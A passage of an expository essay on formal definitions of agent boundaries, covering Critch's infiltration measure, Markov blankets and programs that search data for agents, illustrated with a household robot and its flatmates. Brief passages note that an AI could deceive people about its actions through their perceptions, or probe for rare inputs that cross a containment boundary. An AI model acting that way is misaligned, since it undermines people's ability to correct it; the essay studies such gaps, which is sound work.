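This is a small number for an environment that controls the interior a quarter of the time. Infiltration falls faster than control does, so if the environment sets the interior half as often, only one time in eight, the infiltration drops to about 0.011 bits, a quarter of what it was.

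James, Barnett and Crutchfield argue in *Information Flows?* (2015) that conditional mutual information does not measure information flowing from one place to another. To adapt their example to the flat, suppose a bit inside the robot flips whenever the stairwell light is on. Neither the robot's present bit nor the light alone helps predict the next bit, but together they determine it. Infiltration is one bit, but James and colleagues object to calling it a flow because that information comes from the pair and not from the light alone. It still seems right to count it for a boundary, because the light does change the robot's interior.

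Critch's measure also does better than transfer entropy, a similar measure that conditions on a system's whole past instead of its present state. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes two variables that copy each other's values at every step. Each variable's own past predicts its next value perfectly, so transfer entropy is zero even though each completely controls the other. If an interior and an environment exchanged random bits in this way, with no boundary between them, infiltration would correctly be one full bit.

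### Decision rules that keep themselves going

The last part of the definition concerns decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present interior, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for the next interior and actions:

r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A)

Δ denotes a set of probability distributions. The rule does not take E as an input, so it describes the system as if its surroundings could affect its decisions only through its perceptions. The true probabilities may also depend on E. Critch measures the gap between the rule and the true probabilities with a "description error", which is zero only when they agree exactly. In that case the next interior and actions depend on V, A and P alone, so knowing E cannot improve the prediction and infiltration must be zero.

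One of the error measures Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using the wrong probabilities. By this measure, the smallest error any decision rule can achieve exactly equals the infiltration. In the example above, the best rule is to toss a fair coin, and its error is 0.046 bits per step. A similar idea has been called informational closure since 2006. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains that a system is closed in this sense if one can describe it without reference to its environment.

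A rule can describe a system accurately even if the system makes bad decisions. For example, a flatmate who burns the toast every morning may be very easy to predict.

The system counts as self-perpetuating only if the rule keeps fitting it for some time. Infiltration must stay fairly low, and the system's own choices must not make the rule false. For example, a rule that leads a bacterium into bleach soon stops fitting, because the bacterium dies. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular, since the system survives by continuing to be the kind of decision-maker that survives in this way. He also defines a counterpart for the environment, a "situation rule" that predicts the next environment and perceptions without using information about the interior. It works perfectly only when exfiltration is zero. To survive, the organism also needs its surroundings to stay hospitable enough, which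 Critch describes as having a niche.

These conditions seem too easy to meet. A stone on a shelf follows the rule "stay as you are", and by following it, the stone ensures that the rule continues to hold. Any function of the right form counts as a decision rule, so the mathematics does not exclude the stone. A robot that protected everything with this kind of boundary would protect the mugs as well as the flatmates. Friston's low-entropy condition similarly failed to exclude a petrified stone.

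Critch noticed the similarity to active inference only after a second draft, when he found a nearly identical diagram in a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. He found the agreement encouraging but rejects the textbook's assumption that living systems minimise free energy, for three reasons. Many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising. Organisms can also bargain collectively, which lets them save energy and spend it on other goals. And he thinks organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they keep surprise low. The first reason is weaker against versions of the theory in which a system only behaves *as if* it minimised free energy. Both approaches now also allow for leaky boundaries. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns every point in space a number between 0 and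 1 for how strongly a local blanket separates inside from outside.

### Two paramecia and a virus

Living things sometimes open their boundaries to others. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open its boundary in a way that lets Bailey's own rule keep operating and determine whether Bailey opens up too. The DNA that then enters Bailey's interior crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it, because Bailey's decision rule kept operating throughout.

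A virus that injected the same length of DNA into Bailey could produce just as much infiltration. The number of bits measures how much got in, but one has to know Bailey's rule to tell whether it would have admitted the DNA. Likewise, a vaccination that a flatmate has agreed to could produce as much infiltration as an identical one given in their sleep.

Some apparent violations don't count as crossings under this definition. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), which applies the definition to problems in alignment, Critch writes that an AI should not interfere with people's ability to decide whether to correct it, including by interfering with their perceptions. But infiltration excludes influence that arrives through P. If the robot lies to a flatmate about what it did with the sandwich, the flatmate takes in the lie through P, so it adds nothing to the total. A robot could therefore manipulate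 people while keeping infiltration at zero.

### Would counting bits be more objective than asking?

Critch believes that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and easier to identify. He argues that different observers can often detect a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables", whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. To contain an AI, he would define its box by information flow and leave preferences out of the definition, whereas some people have suggested that a well-aligned AI would stay in its box because we prefer it to. Critch also hopes that natural boundaries could help describe the scope of a job, an idea he calls scoped consequentialism.

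The contrast with preferences is less sharp than this suggests. A preference is also a fact about the world, and one could read a simple program's preferences straight from its code. Infiltration depends on V, which a boundary tends to hide. In the earlier example, an observer who recorded both bits for 100 steps would gather about 4.6 bits of evidence, enough to favour the leak over no leak by odds of roughly 24 to 1, but an observer who could not see the interior bit would learn nothing about the leak. *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025), which tries to find agents in raw data, acknowledges that we can't look inside humans in enough detail. People's boundaries may therefore be harder to observe than their preferences, since one can at least ask people what they want. Critch's variables also describe the whole world without simplification, so anyone who counts bits has to use a coarser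 description, and different descriptions may give different counts.

Critch also conjectures that when many living systems share a space, standard ways of respecting boundaries will emerge among them. Respect for boundaries would be a "Schelling" concept, one that parties converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. He thinks preferences stated in terms of mutual information and causation are more likely to win wide agreement than idiosyncratic ones, because those terms mean the same thing to very different minds. His human example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that protects the autonomy of people in experiments.

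Critch labels this as speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it. Even if there is, the norm might still be a convention in Lewis's sense, since an obvious solution can have a workable alternative. Critch's argument makes respect for boundaries less arbitrary in O'Connor's sense, meaning that it was likely to emerge, but doesn't rule out that another norm could have taken its place.

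### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant praised the post highly in a comment, especially for tracking the direction of influence, but disagreed with several parts of the model, including the split between active and passive boundary. He preferred to define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the interior, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Under these definitions, the two parts could overlap.

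If both sides can move a surface, we measure a leak whether we call the surface active or passive, even when nothing gets past it. A hand on a door, for example, moves when its owner pushes and also when somebody opens the door from the other side. For a simple version, let V and E be independent fair coin flips at each step, and let the surface between them copy V half the time and E the other half. E's effect on the surface counts as infiltration if we call the surface active, and V's effect counts as exfiltration if we call it passive. The leak is about 0.31 bits either way.

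Critch replied that he had only said that each part was "primarily" under one side's control. One could divide the boundary into many small features and assign each to A or P by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much credit each joint contributor deserves. Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an older draft, but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural, since some features seem to be controlled by both sides or neither. The surface in the example is such a feature, because its two sides deserve exactly equal credit. A finer division would help with a hand only if most of its features had one dominant cause.

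Garrabrant also objected to treating the parts of the model as fixed physical things. *Boundaries vs Frames* distinguishes dividing up the objects in the world from factoring the world's possible states, which means describing each state by separate features that together determine it. An organism may correspond to a set of atoms, but a gene, a meme or an algorithm does not, and Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful than physical ones. He argues that researchers who start from a ready-made list of objects have already done half the work of finding boundaries, and that the list could be wrong.

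Critch largely agreed. He wanted his concept to cover social boundaries, which are hard to express in terms of particles, and proposed calling one version a "boundary part" and the other a "boundary factor". Garrabrant accepted the point about wording. A harder, unresolved problem is that someone has to choose the features once boundaries can be abstract. Garrabrant had hoped to discover a single true way of factoring the world, but writes that he no longer thinks things will be that simple. The physical version also has trouble with things that move, an objection that *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) raised mainly against Critch.

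Garrabrant's last objection was that Critch places boundaries in a linear time that he takes as given. Garrabrant thinks that time and boundaries are both mostly about screening off, so a theory of boundaries should not assume time from the start. He admits that this is hard to turn into practical advice, and that a useful theory with a simple notion of time is better than none. Critch had already said that he was deliberately leaving out relativity and quantum mechanics, and that he did not think the length of a time step was crucial.

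The length of a step can determine whether infiltration is zero. Suppose the environment is a fresh coin flip at each step, P copies it one step later, and V copies P one step after that. Infiltration is zero because all influence passes through P. If we record the same system only at every second step, the coin in one record determines V in the next, but P in the first record holds an older, unrelated coin. Infiltration is then one bit. Similarly, a robot that recorded the flat once a minute would wrongly conclude that almost everything a flatmate saw had reached them without passing through their eyes.

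### Which histories of the world?

Infiltration and exfiltration also depend on φ, the probability distribution over histories of the world. The table shows variations on the leaking-bit example. Its last column shows how much switching E from 0 to 1, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance that the next interior bit is 1.

| How the interior gets its next bit | What happens in the assumed histories | Infiltration, bits per step | Effect of switching E |
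|---|---|---|---|
| Copies E a quarter of the time | E is a fair coin | 0.046 | 25 points |
| Copies E a quarter of the time | E is 1 in 99% of cases | 0.002 | 25 points |
| Copies E a quarter of the time | E is always 1 | 0 | 25 points |
| Always copies E | E is a fair coin and P always matches it | 0 | 100 points |

The physical link is the same in the first three rows, but the infiltration falls to zero as the environment stops varying. By this measure, the boundaries in a sealed kitchen where nothing ever happens would seem perfect. The last row repeats the thermometer problem. P carries the same value as E, so the count does not include an influence that bypasses P completely.

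Using the true distribution for our world as φ would include all the accidents that actually happen to a system, but no observer knows that distribution, and in a simulation somebody has to choose it. A sensible choice would include the events that the world's mechanisms can produce, such as doors slamming and pans boiling over, but identifying them requires a causal model. With such a model, one can ask directly what would happen if E changed.

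The last column of the table shows what Janzing and colleagues call the average causal effect. This average is zero for the robot's bit that flips whenever the stairwell light is on, if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the light turns as many zeros into ones as ones into zeros. The effect appears only if one switches the light while holding the robot's present bit fixed. Another measure is channel capacity, the most information a link could carry under any pattern of inputs, which is 0.046 bits in each of the first three rows. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure the influence inputs have at their usual frequencies, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Capacity seems the better choice for protecting people from a capable AI, which might seek out the rare input that gets through.

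Interventions can also help with the stone on the shelf. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water, but it does not adapt if somebody widens the pipe. People usually would adapt, if they knew about the change. A thermostat is a less clear case. It would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the paper counts the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. This test identifies agency but does not by itself locate an agent's edge.

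Such experiments are easy to run in software but much harder to justify on people. To check directly that a flatmate's boundary holds, the robot would have to change something outside, keep everything the flatmate perceives the same, and see whether anything inside them changes. If the boundary leaks, the experiment itself crosses it, and without the flatmate's agreement that may well be a violation.

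## Finding a boundary in data without first naming the agent

Critch's measure of infiltration applies to an interior that somebody has already marked off, but the first requirement for a causal boundary was that an agent can locate it without such help. Suppose the household robot has a year of readings from every thermometer, camera and switch in the flat, in unlabelled columns. A label such as "second flatmate, position" would already reveal that there is a second flatmate and which readings belong to her. Without labels, the robot would have to work out from the numbers alone that some of them describe a person, and where that person ends.

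### An agent that might turn left or right

The alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat argues that, without first naming the agent, we cannot use Markov blankets to find the boundary of anything that moves in response to its surroundings. His colleague Abram Demski published the argument in 2023. It starts from a causal graph in which each node stands for one small place at one moment, so the graph describes physics and has no nodes for people or objects. A Markov blanket in this graph is a fixed set of nodes.

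Drawing a blanket around a fixed set of nodes works only for an agent that stays put or follows a path settled in advance. Suppose a flatmate is in the hall, and a minute later she will be in the kitchen if the kettle has whistled and in the bathroom if it hasn't. A blanket around the kitchen's nodes for that minute encloses her only if the kettle whistles. A blanket around both rooms always encloses her, but also encloses an empty room. No fixed set of nodes contains all of her and nothing else in both cases.

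Observing the outcome does not help identify a Markov blanket, because screening off is a property of the whole probability distribution before any outcome is known. Once an observer knows the value of every node, there is nothing left to learn about any of them, so every set of nodes trivially qualifies as a blanket.

One could draw a different graph, with a node for "the flatmate at 8:01" wherever she is, or one node for each of her neurons. It is then easy to put a Markov blanket around her, but whoever drew the graph had to identify her first to choose those nodes.

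### Boundaries made from derived quantities

Wentworth replied that Eisenstat's argument covers only what he calls structural blankets, which consist of nodes in a graph. Any quantity computable from the state of the world could serve as a blanket if it screens off inside from outside. Demski's examples were the temperature of the skin's surface and the light falling on it, which have values wherever the skin is. Demski then conceded that the original argument rested on an unnecessary assumption that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model.

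Wentworth raised an objection to his own reply and judged it basically correct. The objection was that we can't tell which quantities make up an agent's blanket without knowing where the agent will be, so if we do know the quantities, we have presumably located the agent already. Demski rejected the second claim, because somebody can know that skin temperature belongs to a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right, but the difficulty remains, because a rule that computes skin temperature from the state of every point in the flat has to recognise skin, and somebody has to write or find that rule.

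*The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) gives a precise definition of such derived boundaries. Let X be the state of the whole system, from which three quantities are computed: M for one part, N for the other and B for what lies between them. B is a Markov boundary if it screens off M from N. The definition does not specify how to compute these quantities, and some choices satisfy it trivially. For instance, if B is a copy of M, it screens off M from everything. The definition can therefore be used to test a proposed boundary, but it provides no method for finding one.

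Derived quantities may also lack a clear causal meaning. Demski suspected that this would be the main drawback of Wentworth's reply, since Critch wants a boundary to have inputs and outputs. For example, "the temperature of whatever the robot is holding" rises if somebody heats the mug in the robot's hand, but also if the robot swaps that mug for a hotter one, without any change to either mug. What would happen if this temperature were ten degrees higher therefore depends on how it was raised. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use a variable only if it is fully clear how to measure and intervene on it, because otherwise its causal relations to other variables are ill-defined.

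### Labels that move with the object

Beck and Ramstead have built a program that tries to find moving boundaries in data. They start from the problem that blankets are too common, since every microscopic element has one at every moment. Much of the earlier literature therefore also required a blanket to keep the same members over time. Beck and Ramstead object that this excludes a flame, which keeps moving on to new fuel, but admits any arbitrary stretch of the fuse the flame burns along. They instead choose the division that gives the most compact description of how the whole system behaves.

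The model has two layers. The lower layer holds the measurements, such as the position of each particle. The upper layer holds three small sets of hidden quantities, which summarise the environment, the boundary and the interior. At every moment, each particle is labelled "outside", "boundary" or "inside", and its measurements depend on the matching set. The sets for inside and outside cannot affect each other directly. A particle can change its label over time, but it must become part of the boundary before it can go from inside to outside.

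This handles the case of the flatmate in the hall. The program treats the labels as uncertain and infers them, so it can assign them to the kitchen on some mornings and to the bathroom on others.

To fit the model, the program alternates between inferring the labels from the summaries and inferring the summaries from the labels. Each run gets a score that is higher for a closer fit to the data and lower for unnecessary complexity. Separate runs can give different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each simulation and reported the run with the best score.

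They first tried it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row and knock one another back and forth. An older method with fixed membership found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. A ball belonged to the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so the boundary was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the still balls formed the boundary, the ball swinging on one side was the object, and the ball swinging on the other was the environment.

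Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in two ways, as a single pendulum or as two groups of balls that hit each other. That makes both solutions reasonable, but the object is different in each. In the first, the object disappears from one end of the row and reappears at the other, so a robot told to leave it alone would have to protect a different ball after each collision.

The burning fuse is a better test of a moving boundary. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 places and 800 moments. They did not tell the program that there was a flame or where it was. The best-scoring solution labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When one flame went out partway along the fuse, its labels disappeared at about the same time.

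Some runs converged on what Beck and Ramstead call "less sensible solutions". In one of these, the object was the burnt stretch behind the flame, and the boundary was the region that released heat. Treating the flame as the object scored clearly better. But the score does not depend on the task, and for someone whose job is to sweep up the ash, the burnt stretch is the sensible object.

In the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, a single point circles in one region for a while before crossing to another. The program labelled the point "object" on the left, "environment" on the right, and "boundary" while it crossed. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as one object that changes its identity. That may be a useful description of the motion, but the point is not inside anything. A program with labels for inside and outside can therefore assign them even when nothing is enclosed.

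The last simulation came from Particle Lenia, an artificial-life model in which particles attract and repel one another. A random soup of particles gathered into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane later grew rotating structures that resembled flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the program found five:

- an initial disordered state;
- a simple membrane;
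- a complex membrane;
- a disordered nucleus;
- a tight nucleus.

The simple and complex membranes are the same membrane before and after it changed shape, and the same is true of the two nuclei. So the program had found stages in the cell's life as well as parts of the cell. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching from one object to another. Kirchhoff and colleagues count a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes as one organism, but this program might well count them as two. A robot told to protect the membrane would then need to know that both labels referred to the same membrane.

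Beck and Ramstead say that their program divides systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It assumes linear dynamics and treats anything non-linear as noise. It also assumes that label changes do not depend on what the boundary is doing, so without new data the labels soon become no better than guesses. If the flatmate walked out of view, the robot would quickly lose track of where her boundary was.

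### Sorting unlabelled recordings

Unsupervised Agent Discovery, a program released in December 2025, starts with a table of numbers recorded over time and discards the columns that hardly vary. It then groups remaining columns that share a lot of information into clusters and tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket. A cluster passes if the mutual information that remains across its blanket is below a threshold. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters. Once the clusters pass, it labels each column as sensory, active, internal or external.

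In tests on simulated agents that followed simple rules in a shared environment, the program quickly merged agents that interacted or used the same resources. The procedure makes this likely, because interaction causes the blanket test to fail, and the program responds to failure by forming larger clusters. Two flatmates who cook together every evening could be identified as a single agent. Raising the threshold would help to keep them apart, but a threshold of 0.05 bits per step would already accept the leak of 0.046 bits that occurs when the environment sets an interior bit a quarter of the time.

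It also treated several solar panels in different places as one agent, because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. The author came to think that this made sense, because in a table of numbers, two devices that always do the same thing look like one device recorded twice. The method would also merge four smoke alarms in a flat, although someone changing their batteries would need to know that there were four.

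Two further weaknesses are likely to matter outside a simulation. The program misclassifies variables that rarely change during the recording, so the author rewrote the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. It can also misplace boundaries if something unrecorded affects several agents at once.

### Starting from a given division

In *Causal blankets* (2020), Fernando Rosas and colleagues derive a boundary's sensory and active variables from data, without assuming a steady state. They group together all the past histories of one side that give the same predictions about what the other side will do next. For example, a thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees responds in the same way to 12 degrees and to 15, so its sensory variable only needs to record whether the room is below 19 degrees. This gives a definite procedure for constructing Wentworth's derived quantities. However, a scientist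 first has to divide the system into two parts, and every such division has exactly one causal blanket, even if it groups unrelated objects together. Rosas and colleagues use integrated information to measure how well a division fits a loop of perception and action, which could help to rank the candidate divisions. If some variables go unrecorded, the blanket can still be good for prediction, but its predictions are not guaranteed to hold after an intervention. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) had earlier tried to extend similar definitions from fixed sets of variables to patterns.

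Kenton and colleagues use experiments instead of the recordings that the other methods use. In their simplest example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns of this, it should start choosing left. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops adapting once its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The method treats a variable that passes both tests as a decision, and assigns decisions and goals linked in this way to the same agent.

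The method gives a wrong answer when two agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an "assistance game", in which a robot helps a human achieve a goal that only the human fully knows, and it assigns all of their decisions to one agent. Similarly, it could not tell a household robot apart from a flatmate whose goals the robot fully shared. They hope to correct this in later work. The result also depends on the variables in the model. If the modeller leaves out what an agent really wants, the method will treat whatever leads directly to it as the goal. The level of detail may also determine whether the method finds any agent at all.

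### Tests and proposals from 2026

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested whether lifelike objects have Markov blankets at their visible edges. The objects were spots in a simulated chemical reaction, which grow, divide, compete for a substance they feed on, and die. Pearson found the spots with a standard image-processing method that separates bright regions from the background, then measured how much information the average concentration in a spot's core shares with the average in a ring just outside the spot.

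The core and ring shared about 0.11 bits of information. If the flow of chemicals across the edge were a blanket, knowing it would reduce this to almost nothing. Instead, the figure rose by 73%, to about 0.19 bits. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside, so once the flow is known, one concentration gives information about the other. Knowing the concentrations at the edge did reduce the shared information, but only by 19%. Knowing the flow also increased the shared information when a second method was used to find the spots.

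A thicker boundary did work. Pearson used a band of the surrounding chemicals as the boundary and measured how much information the core still shared with a ring beyond it. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels. For comparison, he repeated the measurement with disks of the same size placed where there was no spot. The table gives his results converted to bits. Values at or below zero are noise and are shown as zero.

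| Width of the band | Bits still shared, spots | Bits still shared, empty disks |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flow across the edge only | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 pixels | 0.05 | 0 |
| 24 pixels | 0 | 0 |

The empty disks are a serious problem for finding agents by looking for blankets. Any patch of this chemical field has a blanket if the band around it is thick enough, because chemicals affect only their near neighbours. The spots differ only in needing a band about 8 pixels thicker. A program might use that difference, but it would then be searching for places where screening off is harder than usual. Pearson tested averages at a single instant, so the spots could still have thin blankets over their whole histories. But empty patches might have those too, since the same chemistry governs them.

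*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adds human purposes to Beck and Ramstead's program. A designer specifies what an object has to do, and the program looks for a boundary that fits both the data and these requirements. In one simulation, the same physical data produced a boundary of 10 measured points under the requirements for an espresso cup and 8 under those for a travel mug. The data barely favoured one division over another. The best division was only about 1.2 times as probable as the runner-up, a difference of about 0.17 in log probability.

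Possati also specifies when requirements can overrule the data. Each division receives a penalty for the requirements it fails to meet, and the runner-up wins only if its advantage in penalties is greater than the gap in how well the data support the two divisions. With a large gap and weak requirements, the program behaves like the original. The more strongly the data support a boundary, the stronger the requirements must be to change it, so people's purposes matter most when that support is weak. We can't tell from a simulated cup how large the gap would be for a person, a room or a computer process.

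*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes to find the right level of detail automatically by choosing the level with the most effective information. This is the number of bits that the present state gives about the next one if every present state is equally likely. Suppose a system has four states. The first three each lead with equal probability to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.81 bits. If we treat the first three as one state, the coarser description has more effective information, 1 bit, because each of its two states always leads to itself.

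The draft would then search the chosen level for clusters with strong internal links and weak links between them, and treat the gaps between clusters as the edges of agents. It argues that natural selection makes the two steps agree, but reports no experiments. It also assumes a complete table of the probabilities of going from any state to any other, which would have about a trillion entries for just 20 on-off variables. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats an agent's boundary as dependent on scale and as the solution to an optimisation problem.

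### What people still supplied

None of these methods requires a person to set the final boundary by hand, but each starts from choices that people made.

| Method | What it works out | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and Ramstead | Which elements are inside, outside or on the boundary at each moment | The measurements, the maximum number of objects, the size and form of the model, and the rule for choosing a run |
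| Unsupervised Agent Discovery | Clusters and the role of each variable | The recorded variables, the initial number of clusters, and thresholds for activity and leakage |
| *Causal blankets* | Sensory and active variables | The division into two parts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Decisions, goals and the agents they belong to | The variables, and ways to measure and change each one |
| Pearson | Whether a proposed blanket screens off inside from outside | The method of finding spots, the summaries of inside and outside, and the candidate blankets |
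| Possati | A boundary that fits both data and purpose | The measurements, the requirements and their weights |

Some of these choices matter little. A machine can pick the run with the best score by following a rule, and the limit of 11 objects in the simulated cell seems harmless because the program left six unused. Thresholds matter more, because changing one can merge two agents or split them. A machine's ability to make such choices doesn't settle whether they make a boundary conventional.

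The choice of variables is the hardest to do without. The cradle program received the movements of five balls, not of the atoms in them, so somebody had already decided that each ball was one thing. The fuse program received readings from fixed places and had to pick out the flame on its own. That trial is the best evidence that a program can meet the requirement, at least when the measurements suit the problem. But the data in all of these trials came from simulations, whose makers knew what was in them and could record whatever they liked, whereas a camera in a kitchen would record only the flatmates' surfaces.

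People learn to pick out other people and animals from what they see and hear, and Unsupervised Agent Discovery takes this as proof that the problem has a solution. It is a good reason not to call the problem impossible, but people start with senses and expectations that evolution has shaped, and other people spend years pointing things out to them. A robot that learned from human data would have had the same kind of help.

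## Whether picking one blanket among many is a convention

People supplied something to every program that searches for boundaries, if only the list of variables. A critic can turn this into a general argument:

1. Any system of interesting size has a great many Markov blankets.
2. Which of them an observer finds depends on the variables, the scale of description and the amount of leakage the observer tolerates.
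3. Nothing in the system settles those matters, so someone has to choose.
4. A boundary that someone has to choose is as conventional as a task domain.

If the argument works, the household robot gains nothing by looking for blankets, since it would only replace the flatmates' conventions with those of whoever built its software. Researchers on both sides largely accept the argument's first two steps, but the last two are much weaker.

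### A blanket for every interior

Bruineberg and colleagues use a burglar alarm to show how Pearl's recipe works. Movement in the house, caused by a burglar or a cat, can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to ring the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes rings when the alarm is silent. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. Once someone knows the state of both, learning about the cat doesn't change their estimate of how likely John is to ring.

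Because the recipe works for any interior, even a small network has many blankets. In this network of eight variables, 110 different interiors have a blanket that leaves at least one variable outside. One of these interiors consists of the burglar and Gloria's call, a pair we wouldn't ordinarily call a thing, and its blanket is the cat, the movement and the alarm. Each added variable doubles the number of sets to choose from.

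Active inference has more requirements than Pearl's recipe, but they still don't determine a single partition. Friston and several co-authors wrote in 2021, as quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, "There is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition." Starting from different internal states, or from a different number of them, gives a different partition. Beck and Ramstead likewise need a further principle, simplicity, to choose among the partitions their program could make.

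The second step of the argument is also easy to support. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that in Friston's simulated soup, two particles counted as linked when one affected the other's chemistry, but the mechanical forces between them did not count. Including those forces, or using a different cut-off for what makes a link, would have changed the network. In the flat, too, the result would depend on what a robot traced, because the kitchen walls stop most heat but let most radio signals through.

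### The hammer in the patient's blanket

Pearl blankets are part of a model, while Friston blankets are supposed to be boundaries in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues link each kind to a different research project. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to guess at things it can't observe, and a blanket is a shortcut that shows which variables matter for the guess. In "inference within a model", the scientist represents the organism and its surroundings as one network and looks for the organism's boundary in it. The second project is the one that could help a robot, but the knee-jerk reflex shows how it can go wrong.

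A doctor tests a patient's reflexes by tapping the knee with a hammer, which activates neurons in the spinal cord, and the leg kicks. The patient could also decide to kick, in which case a motor command from the brain activates the same neurons. Suppose we take the motor command as the interior. Its blanket contains the patient's intention, which is its parent, the spinal neurons, which are its child, and the hammer, which is the other parent of the spinal neurons. Under Friston's rule for sorting the blanket, the hammer is one of the patient's sensory states because the doctor's intention moves it from outside.

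Taking the spinal neurons as the interior doesn't help, because the other person's kick then becomes part of the blanket, and nothing in the graph shows that it came from somebody else.

Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate the obvious objection that the model is too crude. The hammer stretches a tendon, which produces a nerve signal that activates the neurons. If the model includes those steps, the nerve signal replaces the hammer in the blanket. Their answer, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Anderson, is that there is always a cause closer in, so the blanket would move inward to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or to the ions at the last gate.

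That retreat happens because the chosen interior was so small. If we took everything under the patient's skin as the interior, a detailed enough graph would place the blanket somewhere near the skin. Pearl's recipe finds a boundary for whatever interior we choose, and in this example we hadn't chosen the whole patient. In a published commentary on the paper, Marco Facchin calls the procedure circular because one has to identify the thing before one can find its blanket. This objection holds against Pearl's recipe, but it is weaker against a program like Beck and Ramstead's, which infers the interior and the boundary together.

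Getting from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket therefore requires extra assumptions. Bruineberg and colleagues describe three positions a proponent could take. A literalist holds that the world is a network of nested blankets, which is a large philosophical claim that mathematics cannot establish. A realist holds that the blankets in a good model represent real boundaries, and so must justify the choice of model. Once the model is justified, they argue, the blanket adds little. An instrumentalist treats blankets as useful fictions, which Bruineberg and colleagues find less problematic but also less interesting.

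Some realists try to narrow the choice by counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. But researchers have also described the Earth's climate in these terms, as well as the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The test is therefore too broad to pick out the flatmates.

### Many boundaries need not mean arbitrary ones

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2022 with commentaries. In his commentary, Friston writes that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same thing applied in different settings, one static and one changing over time. Ramstead agrees and compares them to the number 1, which is the same number whether it is treated as one of the whole numbers, where none lie between 1 and 2, or one of the real numbers, where infinitely many do.

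This may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't show which blanket in a model corresponds to an edge in the world. Friston is clearer on that point, saying that no blanket or scale is privileged, but it doesn't follow that the divisions are arbitrary, because there can be many ways to carve nature at its joints. The metaphor supports him, since a butcher can joint a chicken in several ways even though most possible cuts would go through bone.

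Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy likewise think that having many blankets doesn't threaten realism, because each is a real pattern of dependence, even if some are more interesting than others. They value the free energy principle because it describes how systems keep their boundaries intact, "however initially identified". We can already tell organisms from their surroundings well enough without it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as biology, since a theory of agents can be true without yielding one boundary for each agent. But a robot that has to find the boundary lacks the step that Kiefer and Hohwy leave to common sense.

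Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz object to the sharp contrast between treating a blanket as a tool and treating it as something real. A scientist might start with a blanket as a convenient way to simplify a system, then add features that matter for that kind of system, such as the way a cell produces its own membrane. As the model's causal claims become more specific, it gradually moves from a tool towards a description of something real. Seth and colleagues are persuasive about how evidence for a boundary builds up, but two rival boundaries could both gain support this way.

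Kathryn Nave raises a different problem. Active inference takes the cell membrane as its standard example of a blanket, but organisms keep destroying and rebuilding their boundaries. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes, so a blanket made of particular molecules would not last as long as the robot's task of washing up.

Beck and Ramstead's program handles turnover by letting labels move from one particle to another. Nave's further point is harder to answer. A cell's own activity maintains its membrane, so the membrane doesn't last once the cell stops working, whereas the beam connecting two pendulum clocks is still there after they wind down. A blanket describes how the membrane limits what the cell can do, but not how the cell keeps making it. Vicente Raja and colleagues make a similar criticism.

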